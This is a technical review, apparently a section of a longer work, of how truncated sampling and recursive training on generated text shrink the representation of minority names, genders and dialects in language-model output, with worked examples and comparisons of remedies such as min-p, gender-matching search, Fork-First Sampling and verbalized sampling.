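In the second model, the common names hold 88.9% of the probability, so a single minority name is enough to reach the threshold and the other nine are cut. In the third, the common names reach 90% on their own, so the last minority name is cut too. Three cuts, each removing at most 10% of the probability, eliminated a group that started with 20%.

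After that, the distribution stops changing, because all four remaining names are needed to reach 90%. In general, this happens once the least likely option has a probability above 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.9, every option that lasts must have a probability above 10%, so at most nine can remain at any point in a text, however many there were originally.

In the sentence about the nurse, the first cut removes "they" and leaves "she" at 76.1% and "he" at 23.9%. Both are above 10%, so every later model has the same figures.

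Temperature has no such stopping point here, because each round sharpens the distribution further. Nine rounds at a temperature of 0.9 have the same effect as one round at 0.39 (0.9 to the power of 9). They would lower "he" from 22% to 4.8%, and more rounds would lower it further.

Real models don't copy their training text exactly. Smoothing would give the deleted names a little probability back, though the next cut would probably remove it. A new model could also learn a name from passages where it wasn't cut. Names could therefore disappear much more slowly than in the table.

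### Model collapse without truncation

Model collapse generally refers to the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models, but researchers define it inconsistently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require a model's average error to rise sharply or grow without limit, while another requires the model to lose the tail of the real data. Losing the tail matters most for minorities, and it can happen with little change in average error.

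A new model can lose the tail even when its training text was sampled without truncation, because any sample is finite. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die rolled ten times without getting a 2, which has about a 16% chance of happening. If the die is then reweighted to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. A name with a 1% chance of appearing in each story will be missing from 37% of samples of 100 stories. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) lists top-p sampling, temperature and finite samples as separate causes of a narrowed tail.

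Training on a finite sample can raise or lower a group's share by chance, but on average the share stays the same, and larger samples make the changes smaller. In the names example, if only chance changed the shares until one name was left, that name would come from the minority one time in five. Truncation, by contrast, removes the same thinly spread options every time, and more data doesn't slow the loss.

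In the names example, three cuts are enough to leave a single name, even with unlimited data. This limits a more reassuring result, which comes from a simple model where outcomes disappear only by chance. In that model, the time until a single outcome remains grows in proportion to the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, if that model holds, humanity could train trillions of AI models before noticing the onset of collapse.

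### Ten generations of GPT-2 and SmolLM2

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how much the decoding method matters. They first trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia articles. Each model was then given the first 256 tokens of each passage and generated the next 256. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on these continuations, and repeated the process until they had nine generations trained on machine-written text.

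The table shows scores for the first model, which was trained on human text, and the last. Perplexity is measured on human text, so lower is better. The diversity score falls when a text repeats its own phrases, and human text scores 88.8. MAUVE measures resemblance to human text and is out of 100 here.

| Model and method | Perplexity | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untruncated | 29.3 to 58.6 | 94.9 to 99.8 | 90.2 to 7.2 |
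| GPT-2, top-p at 0.95 | 29.3 to 49.0 | 92.3 to 86.7 | 91.0 to 57.4 |
| GPT-2, top-k at 50 | 29.3 to 48.4 | 84.6 to 70.2 | 95.2 to 70.0 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 29.2 to 44.6 | 87.8 to 25.1 | 94.2 to 22.7 |
| SmolLM2, untruncated | 13.4 to 14.8 | 90.8 to 91.6 | 91.3 to 83.8 |
| SmolLM2, top-p at 0.95 | 13.4 to 21.8 | 87.4 to 47.4 | 94.4 to 67.4 |
| SmolLM2, top-k at 50 | 13.4 to 19.0 | 82.6 to 57.4 | 95.5 to 68.4 |
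| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.4 to 23.7 | 83.0 to 24.4 | 91.5 to 21.7 |

Truncation caused most of the damage to SmolLM2. The model stayed nearly as good as it was at the start with untruncated sampling, while top-p cut diversity almost in half. Top-p also made different texts more alike, raising their score for shared phrases from 42 to 61. Without truncation, that score fell from 38 to 33.

With GPT-2, by contrast, untruncated sampling gave the worst perplexity of the four methods, and the final text barely resembled human writing. It was more diverse than human text only because so much of it was incoherent. This fits the smoothing account, since each model learns the previous one's errors along with its legitimate rare words and then adds more errors. Top-p kept some of these errors out of the training text. SmolLM2 may have done better without truncation because its tail contained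 less noise, though two models are too few to be sure.

A temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text of the four methods in both models, as one would expect from repeated sharpening. Greedy choice and beam search did even worse, with final perplexities between 78 and 90.

None of these scores measures which people or groups the texts mention. The experiment shows that truncation can make a model's writing less varied over generations, but mentions of a small group might disappear sooner or later than the scores suggest. Every continuation began from a human-written opening, which probably helped keep rare topics in the data.

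### The argument that small communities lose first

Two position papers from 2026 argue that this process will hurt small languages and marginalized communities most. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out that model collapse removes the tail of the data, where these communities' languages, dialects and views are often found. Human text is also expensive to collect, so communities with little money have more reason to use generated text instead. Because generating text is cheap everywhere, machine-written text could become a larger share of the text in a language with few human writers.

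They also object to the estimate of trillions of models because it assumes abundant data. The objection is fair, because if the time to collapse is proportional to the amount of data, models trained on a language with a thousandth as much text will collapse a thousand times sooner.

This is mostly reasoning, and the paper's one measurement supports it only weakly. Jarvis and colleagues calculated GPT-2's perplexity on sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages and found it lower for English and French than for Indonesian and Albanian. When they added sentences generated by the model, the figures for all the languages fell and began to overlap, with Swedish and Polish changing most. But GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so its perplexity would be higher for other languages anyway. A model also tends to give its own sentences a high probability, so adding them lowers the average whether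 or not the model has lost any information. The researchers call the result preliminary. The paper also gives two different figures for the number of generated sentences, 5,000 and 2,000.

They acknowledge that people usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in. Truncation is then unlikely to make the model stop writing in Albanian altogether, though it could still make its Albanian less varied.

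*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2026) examines this kind of loss within a language. It draws on earlier experiments in which translation systems overused the masculine *président* for the English word "president". When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on machine translations, the feminine plural *présidentes*, a correct form that refers to women, disappeared completely. The paper also claims that minority languages and languages with many word endings will suffer disproportionately, but Vanmassenhove presents this as an assumption based on how little of their text is online.

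Good evidence supports the starting point of both arguments, at least for African American English, which models already predict less accurately than standard English. Neither paper measures whether a small community's language deteriorates faster than a large one's when developers retrain models on generated text.

### Keeping the human data

The main reply is that most experiments on collapse discard the human data, which real developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of building each new training set in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* One replaced the old data with the latest model's output, and the other added that output to everything collected so far. They trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose in every generation when the data was replaced,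 but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each generation introduces some random error. When new data replaces the old, these errors add up in full, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When new data is added to the old, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the total error has a limit.

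Accumulation is the more realistic assumption because existing text stays online after a model is trained. But it does not make synthetic text harmless. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that language models got worse as the synthetic share of their training data rose, even without repeated generations of training. Drayson and colleagues found little benefit from mixing in output from earlier generations when the dataset did not grow.

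### Averages and small groups

The proof for linear regression relies on random errors. Truncation shifts the output in the same direction each time, and these shifts add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows very slowly but without limit. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a filter that keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, variety eventually shrinks to nothing even if the data accumulate. The filter selects whole samples, so the result doesn't apply directly to top-p.

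The problem may not show up in the average error for a long time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated stories at a temperature of 0.3, which shifts the output strongly towards common words, and accumulation still kept the average error from rising. If a minority name starts at 1% and truncation removes it from every later batch, its share falls to 0.1% after nine batches, each as large as the original data. If everything else stays in proportion, the average training penalty at that point in the text rises by only about 0.014 nats.

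Keeping a fixed proportion of human data in every training set gives a firmer guarantee that the model will retain minority names. Suppose half of each set is the original human text and half is the previous model's output at *p* = 0.9. In the names example, no minority name can fall below 0.5% in the model, and the group's total share settles at 11.2%. Sampling from the model without truncation would therefore bring back all twenty names. In the truncated output, however, the group's share settles at 2.4%, and only two of the names appear.

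Experiments with images also show that details can disappear while broad categories remain. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained face generators on accumulating data, the faces still varied in gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20%. Each round used 72 fresh real images and 56 generated ones with added noise. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the output still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the noise. A count of bags would have missed this loss because some T-shirts had drifted into the bag category. The datasets were tiny and the noise was not truncation, but a social group could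 similarly keep appearing in stories while its characteristic names or ways of speaking fade.

For text, the closest evidence comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. For five rounds, they trained a small Qwen model on biographies it had generated at a temperature of 0.9, and tested how well it matched real biographies to occupations. The gap between men and women rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, but this is misleading because they measured it on each round's training text, which was increasingly machine-written. But when the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead of continuing real openings, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then fell back to 13.45.

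Proskurina and colleagues discarded the human biographies after the first round and did not compare truncation settings. A direct test of truncation would keep the human text in every round, vary only *p*, and count how often each group appears in output generated with and without truncation. The untruncated counts would show whether the new model had stopped generating mentions of a group or whether truncation had only removed them from the latest output.

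## Ways to reduce the loss, and what they cost

The right remedy depends on whether an outcome is missing because of truncation or because of the model's own probabilities. Every remedy has a drawback, and some newer sampling rules can remove more minority outcomes than top-p does.

### Measuring first

The basic test is to repeat the earlier comparison with an untruncated baseline at several values of *p*. If a group makes up 6% of the untruncated output, measuring its share to within one percentage point takes about 2,200 texts per setting. Che and colleagues recommend that studies of diffusion language models report the model's own bias separately from the bias the sampler adds, and that they also report the temperature and the rule for filling in blanks. For ordinary models, the equivalent details are temperature, top-p, top-k and the order in which the software applies them.

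When researchers try one sampling method at more settings than another, it has more chances to score well by luck. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, avoided this by comparing each method's best score over equal numbers of settings. They ran four methods on school mathematics problems with nine models, before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures. Including a repeat with a second prompt format, this took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. A fairness study could use far fewer temperatures, but it would need the same protection against picking the least biased setting after seeing the results.

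Measuring the share of each group's own writing that falls outside the nucleus takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to generate new text. Researchers can also read the probabilities of the relevant words directly. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether an opening sentence about a concept associated with women or men shifts a model towards female or male words. All four base models shifted in the stereotyped direction. Decoding can't have caused that skew, because it was present before the models had written anything. The method did not work on post-trained models, which gave the relevant words negligible probability at that position, probably because the chat format calls for other tokens there.

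### Changing the cutoff rule

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to truncate less. In the nurse example, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.95 brings back "they". Most models in the accuracy tests described earlier lost little accuracy at ordinary temperatures even without truncation, although small models and base models often lost more.

Another option is to choose the cutoff differently. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability:

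$$P(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}.$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token and $p_{\text{base}}$ is an adjustable setting, with a recommended value of 0.05 to 0.1. The cutoff is high when one token is much more likely than the rest and drops when many tokens are plausible.

In the nurse example, $p_{\max}$ is 70%. The lowest recommended setting, 0.05, puts the cutoff at 3.5% and keeps "they", while the highest, 0.1, puts it at 7% and removes "they". The table compares min-p with three other rules described below.

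| Rule | she | he | they | all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 70% | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 71.4% | 22.4% | 6.1% | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 76.1% | 23.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Locally typical sampling, 0.95 | 71.4% | 22.4% | 6.1% | 0 |
| P-less sampling | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XTC with a threshold of 0.1, when it acts | 0 | 73.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| XTC with a threshold of 0.05, when it acts | 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 25.0% |

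Min-p protects individual tokens but not groups. Top-p can't remove a whole group in one step if the group's total probability is above 1 − *p*, but min-p has no such limit. With four common names at 20% each and twenty minority names at 1% each, min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 2% and removes all twenty minority names, while top-p at 0.9 keeps ten of them. In a more extreme case, with one name at 10% and a hundred names at 0.9% each, min-p at 0.1 removes the hundred names, which together hold 90% of the probability.

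Min-p has a different effect at high temperatures, where it is supposed to be most useful. If the software first applies a temperature of 1.5, min-p at 0.1 keeps "they" and raises its share to 11.7%. It also keeps all twenty minority names, and their total share rises from 20% to 40.4%. The output then overrepresents the minority relative to the model's original probabilities.

Researchers dispute whether min-p improves text. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model Mistral 7B on school mathematics. At a temperature of 1, it scored 30.9% with min-p and 27.7% with top-p; at 1.5, it scored 18.4% and 0.7%. They also reported that human judges preferred min-p's output. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the human scores, those for sampling with temperature alone. When they reanalyzed the data and corrected for the number of comparisons, min-p was significantly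 better in one comparison out of 12. In their own mathematics tests, min-p did better than the other methods only for two models with one of the prompt formats.

After this criticism, Nguyen's team ran a second human study. Min-p outscored the alternatives in some conditions, but only in ones where it scored lower than it did at other settings. Overall, min-p seems to limit the damage from a high temperature, but there is little evidence that it works better than choosing a sensible temperature.

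P-less sampling removes the need to choose a setting. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, set the cutoff at the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens:

$$L = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{1:i-1})^2.$$

The cutoff is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token. In the nurse example it is 0.70² + 0.22² + 0.06², or about 54%, which leaves only "she". In the names example it is 16.2%, which removes every minority name.

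The rule is harshest when there are only two options, because it always removes the less likely one. Suppose their probabilities are *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger. The cutoff, *a*² + *b*², is greater than *ab* + *b*², which equals *b* because the probabilities add up to 1. Even a split of 51% to 49% therefore becomes 100% to 0%. Tan and colleagues offer a looser version for tasks that need variety, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it lowers the cutoff in the nurse example by only about 0.001 percentage points.

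In the paper's tests, p-less sampling did well on mathematics, reasoning and story writing with three models, and people preferred its stories to those from other methods. These results are good reasons to use it for problems with one correct answer. But when a model chooses a character's gender, p-less sampling comes close to always picking the most likely word.

Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by how close their information content (the negative logarithm of their probability) is to the distribution's average, called its entropy. It then keeps the top-ranked tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the nurse example this gives the same result as top-p, but the method can also remove the most likely token. If one name has a probability of 40% and sixty others have 1% each, a threshold of 0.5 keeps fifty of the rare names and removes the common one.

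XTC, short for "exclude top choices", removes likely tokens. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) argue in *XTC* that much repetitive writing comes from a model choosing the most conventional of several good options, and that cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't fix this. The procedure finds every token with a probability above a threshold, such as 10%. If there are at least two, it deletes all of them except the least likely, with a chosen probability. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

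On creative writing prompts, XTC increased the proportion of distinct word pairs by 11% to 15% across four models. In a blind comparison with 150 raters, 62.3% of preferences for creativity went to XTC. At moderate settings, it lowered accuracy in following instructions by up to 1.7 percentage points, while a temperature that produced the same variety lowered it by 8.8. Top-p and locally typical sampling at 0.95 both produced less varied text than sampling without truncation at a temperature of 1.

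XTC does not restore the model's distribution, though. With a threshold of 0.1 and a 50% chance of acting, "he" would appear after "The nurse said that" in 47.7% of cases and "she" in 35%. XTC favors whichever option is just above the threshold, whether or not it refers to a minority group, and it also makes any errors in the tail more likely. With a threshold of 0.05, the unrelated words in the example rise from 2% to 25% whenever XTC acts.

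The papers that introduced min-p, p-less sampling and XTC tested reasoning, mathematics or creative writing, and none of them counted how often social groups appeared in the output. The effects on representation described above follow from the formulas, and nobody appears to have measured them in real text.

### Protecting particular alternatives

A cutoff rule knows nothing about which words refer to people. Some decoders do, so they can protect a particular alternative whatever its probability.

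*First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) did this for grammatical gender in translation. The system first translates an English sentence with beam search. It then lists the gendered words in the translation and their counterparts, such as *el* and *la* or *médico* and *médica* in Spanish, and runs a second search that can change only those words, producing several versions of the translation. It picks the version whose gender matches the pronoun in the English sentence and uses the model's probabilities to break ties.

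They tested it on English sentences in which a pronoun reveals a worker's gender. The table shows the percentage of workers whose gender was translated correctly.

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, width 4 | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Second search and gender matching, width 4 | 76.4% | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| Second search and gender matching, width 20 | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
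| The same, with the correct gender supplied | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |

BLEU scores on ordinary translation tests stayed nearly the same. Most of the gain depended on the matching step. Without it, the second search barely changed accuracy (59.1% for German at width 4), because the model still gave the wrongly gendered version a higher probability. The correct version was often available, but choosing it required a criterion other than probability.

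The method requires a second pass and grammatical tools for each language. It also works only when the gender is clear from the text or supplied by a person. It can handle new forms used by non-binary people, but only if the model can produce them. To test this, Saunders and colleagues added one translation with placeholder endings to each list of German translations, and the system picked it for 92% of 1,826 sentences.

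A story about an invented manager has no correct gender to match, so a decoder needs a target distribution instead. Che and colleagues built such a decoder, Fork-First Sampling, for diffusion language models. It finds the position in the blank text most likely to hold the first pronoun for the main character, and draws that pronoun before the model writes anything else. It can draw from the model's own probabilities or from a target chosen by the developer. The model then fills in the rest as usual.

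The table compares methods for reaching an equal split of women and men in stories written by LLaDA. Fluency is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the number of stories that treat the character's gender as unusual.

| Method | Distance from 50% women, in points | Change in fluency | Stories remarking on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default sampler | 11.6 | – | 0.3% |
| Temperature of 1 | 16.5 | +0.22 | 0.4% |
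| Instruction not to infer gender from the job | 10.6 | −0.03 | 0.2% |
| One-time adjustment of pronoun probabilities | 4.6 | −0.09 | 0.2% |
| Gender stated in the prompt | 0.4 | −0.55 | 3.4% |
| Fork-First Sampling | 0.6 | +0.42 | 0.3% |

Stating the gender in the prompt also reached the target but made the stories less fluent and changed what they were about. The instruction not to infer gender worked mainly because the model left the gender out of about half of the stories. Fork-First Sampling kept the chosen gender in at least 98% of stories and increased computation by about 2%.

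The method also reduced misgendering of people who use less common pronouns. For characters who use *xe*, LLaDA's average share of wrong pronouns fell from 95% to 58% when the method placed the correct pronoun at the first reference. The remaining errors came later in the text, where the model generated pronouns from its own probabilities.

The method can control only choices that depend on a single token, so it doesn't cover names or dialect. Che and colleagues tested it only in English and only on diffusion models. With an ordinary left-to-right model, a program could pick a character's gender at random and put it in the prompt, though judging from the table, this may make the story worse.

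A decoder with a target also requires someone to choose the target. In the "fair" mode of Fork-First Sampling, women and men get equal shares and "they" keeps whatever share the model gives it, so this mode doesn't help a group that the model nearly leaves out. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) instead has GPT-4o look up the proportions for each occupation and cite sources, and uses equal shares across skin tones when GPT-4o reports low confidence or finds no statistics. This is convenient, but the result depends on how well a language model recalls statistics, and a lookup doesn't provide the justification that Zheng and colleagues call for. These tools can also impose a skewed mix, so Che and colleagues recommend that anyone using such a method disclose the target.

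### Asking for several answers

People who use a commercial model with locked settings can't change its decoder, but they can change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose asking the model for, say, five answers with a probability for each. A separate program then has to draw one answer at random using those probabilities, because many post-trained models can describe a distribution but can't sample from it.

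Their explanation for why post-training narrows a model's answers starts with the people who rate them. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal scores for correctness, raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. Suppose α is the strength of this preference, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its base version. Among equally good answers, post-training then raises each base probability to the power

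$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and rescales. This has the same effect as a temperature of 1/γ. If α and β are equal, the effective temperature is 0.5, which in the nurse example lowers "they" from 6% to 0.7%. A request for one joke then tends to produce the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied list.

Asking the model for a list can also get around truncation. In the names example, once the model has listed the four common names and avoids repeating them, each minority name has a 5% chance of coming next, and top-p at 0.9 keeps eighteen of them instead of ten. But the final draw should use the stated probabilities, because drawing evenly from a list of four common and six minority names would give minority names a 60% chance, three times their share in the model.

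With Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied its poems were on a scale where the base model scored 45.4%. After preference training, a direct request scored 10.8%, and verbalized sampling scored about 30%. Human raters also found the results more varied, scoring pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
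|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved most of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them when it could list up to 100, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For Llama 8B, giving probabilities helped slightly (93.8% against 92.4%). Coverage measures only whether an answer appears at all, so making each answer appear at a realistic rate still requires probabilities, either from the model or from another source.

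The method makes the model write several answers where the user may need only one. In smaller models, answer quality fell and variety increased only about half to two thirds as much as in larger models. Some models also fail to give usable probabilities. When Jang and colleagues asked three open models to describe the public's answers to 100 survey questions, one returned a distribution for only 82. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on creative writing, simulated conversations and factual questions, but did not count how often social groups appeared. Stories with different plots can still have similar main characters.

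### Changing the data or the model

Training can change a model's probabilities, while prompts and decoders only work around them. When the model has barely learned a group's language or views, training is the only lasting solution. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, describes four stages at which this knowledge can disappear: initial training, which gives rare facts a weak signal; the model's internal representations; post-training; and truncation. Adjusting the decoder helps only with truncation.

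Additional training can be cheap. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three models' answers with World Values Survey data on how important God is in people's lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered as 63 personas defined by country, sex, age and education. When the Polish model Bielik answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it gave a 5 in 90% of its replies, although 37% of the men surveyed in that group had answered 10.

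They then trained Bielik on other survey answers from the five personas it had represented worst. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Measured bias fell by 16.8%, and results improved for all five personas. But the model now did worst on a completely different set of personas, who were elderly Chinese people rather than Americans. An average would have hidden this change. The study measured results on only one survey question, so it can't show how often such shifts happen, but it is a good reason to check every group after retraining, not only those the training was meant to help.

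*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* describes a remedy that backfired. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic text, two steered its word choices during generation, and one generated ten texts and returned the least toxic. All four reduced toxicity. The researchers then measured how well the altered models predicted harmless tweets.

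One of the steering methods multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words like "gay" or "Muslim", so the typical probability of a token in the second set fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value. The other steering method made the model worse at predicting African American English (AAE) as the setting got stronger. Perplexity on AAE tweets rose from about three times that on matching White-Aligned tweets before steering to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

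Human judges also saw the effect when they compared the altered models' continuations of 100 tweet openings, half of them in AAE, with the original model's. The altered models' text was consistently worse after AAE openings, and it tended to change the subject.

This happened because the methods learned what counts as toxic from biased data. Annotators unfamiliar with AAE often mark it as offensive, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack, so the methods treated the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation and training techniques that cope with biased labels, but they note that annotation is expensive and the techniques are far from perfect. GPT-2 is an old model, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones, but the same mechanism would affect any system that learns from similar labels. Learning from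 such labels can also push a word's probability below the truncation cutoff, as ordinary post-training can.

A newer example comes from *Neutrality Bites* (2026), which examined stories about talking animals written by leading language models. Many of the characters had no stated gender, and most of the others were masculine, so feminine characters nearly disappeared. The paper speculates that developers encourage neutrality to counter known gender bias. Someone who counted only the masculine characters could conclude that the stories had become fairer.

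Developers can also train a model to produce a particular mix of groups. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for targets such as the real gender split in the United Kingdom. It uses a special token for each group, whose probability is meant to match how often the group appears. The paper also checks the results at different temperature, top-k and top-p settings, which is essential for small groups because top-p at 0.9 would turn a 94–6 split between two tokens into 100–0.

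### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists the remedy to try first for each pattern that measurement might reveal.

| What the measurements show | Remedy to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| A group appears without truncation but not with it | A higher *p*, or a low fixed probability floor | More errors in long texts, especially at high temperatures |
| A translation ignores a gender that the source text makes clear | A second search with gender matching | Extra computing and tools for each language |
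| A character's gender is open, and the model strongly favors one | Drawing the gender first, from a stated target | Someone has to justify the target |
| The model can describe a range of answers but keeps giving one | A list with probabilities, and a random draw by a program | Longer output and lower quality in small models |
| The model gives a group's own writing too little probability | More training text from that group | Expense, and possible harm to other groups |

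More than one pattern can be present at once, and the order of the repairs then matters. Suppose a developer retrains a model so that it gives "they" a 6% probability after "The nurse said that", up from 1%. If the product still uses top-p at 0.9, and "she" and "he" together still reach that threshold, "they" will never appear at that point, and the training will seem to have failed when the developer tests the output.
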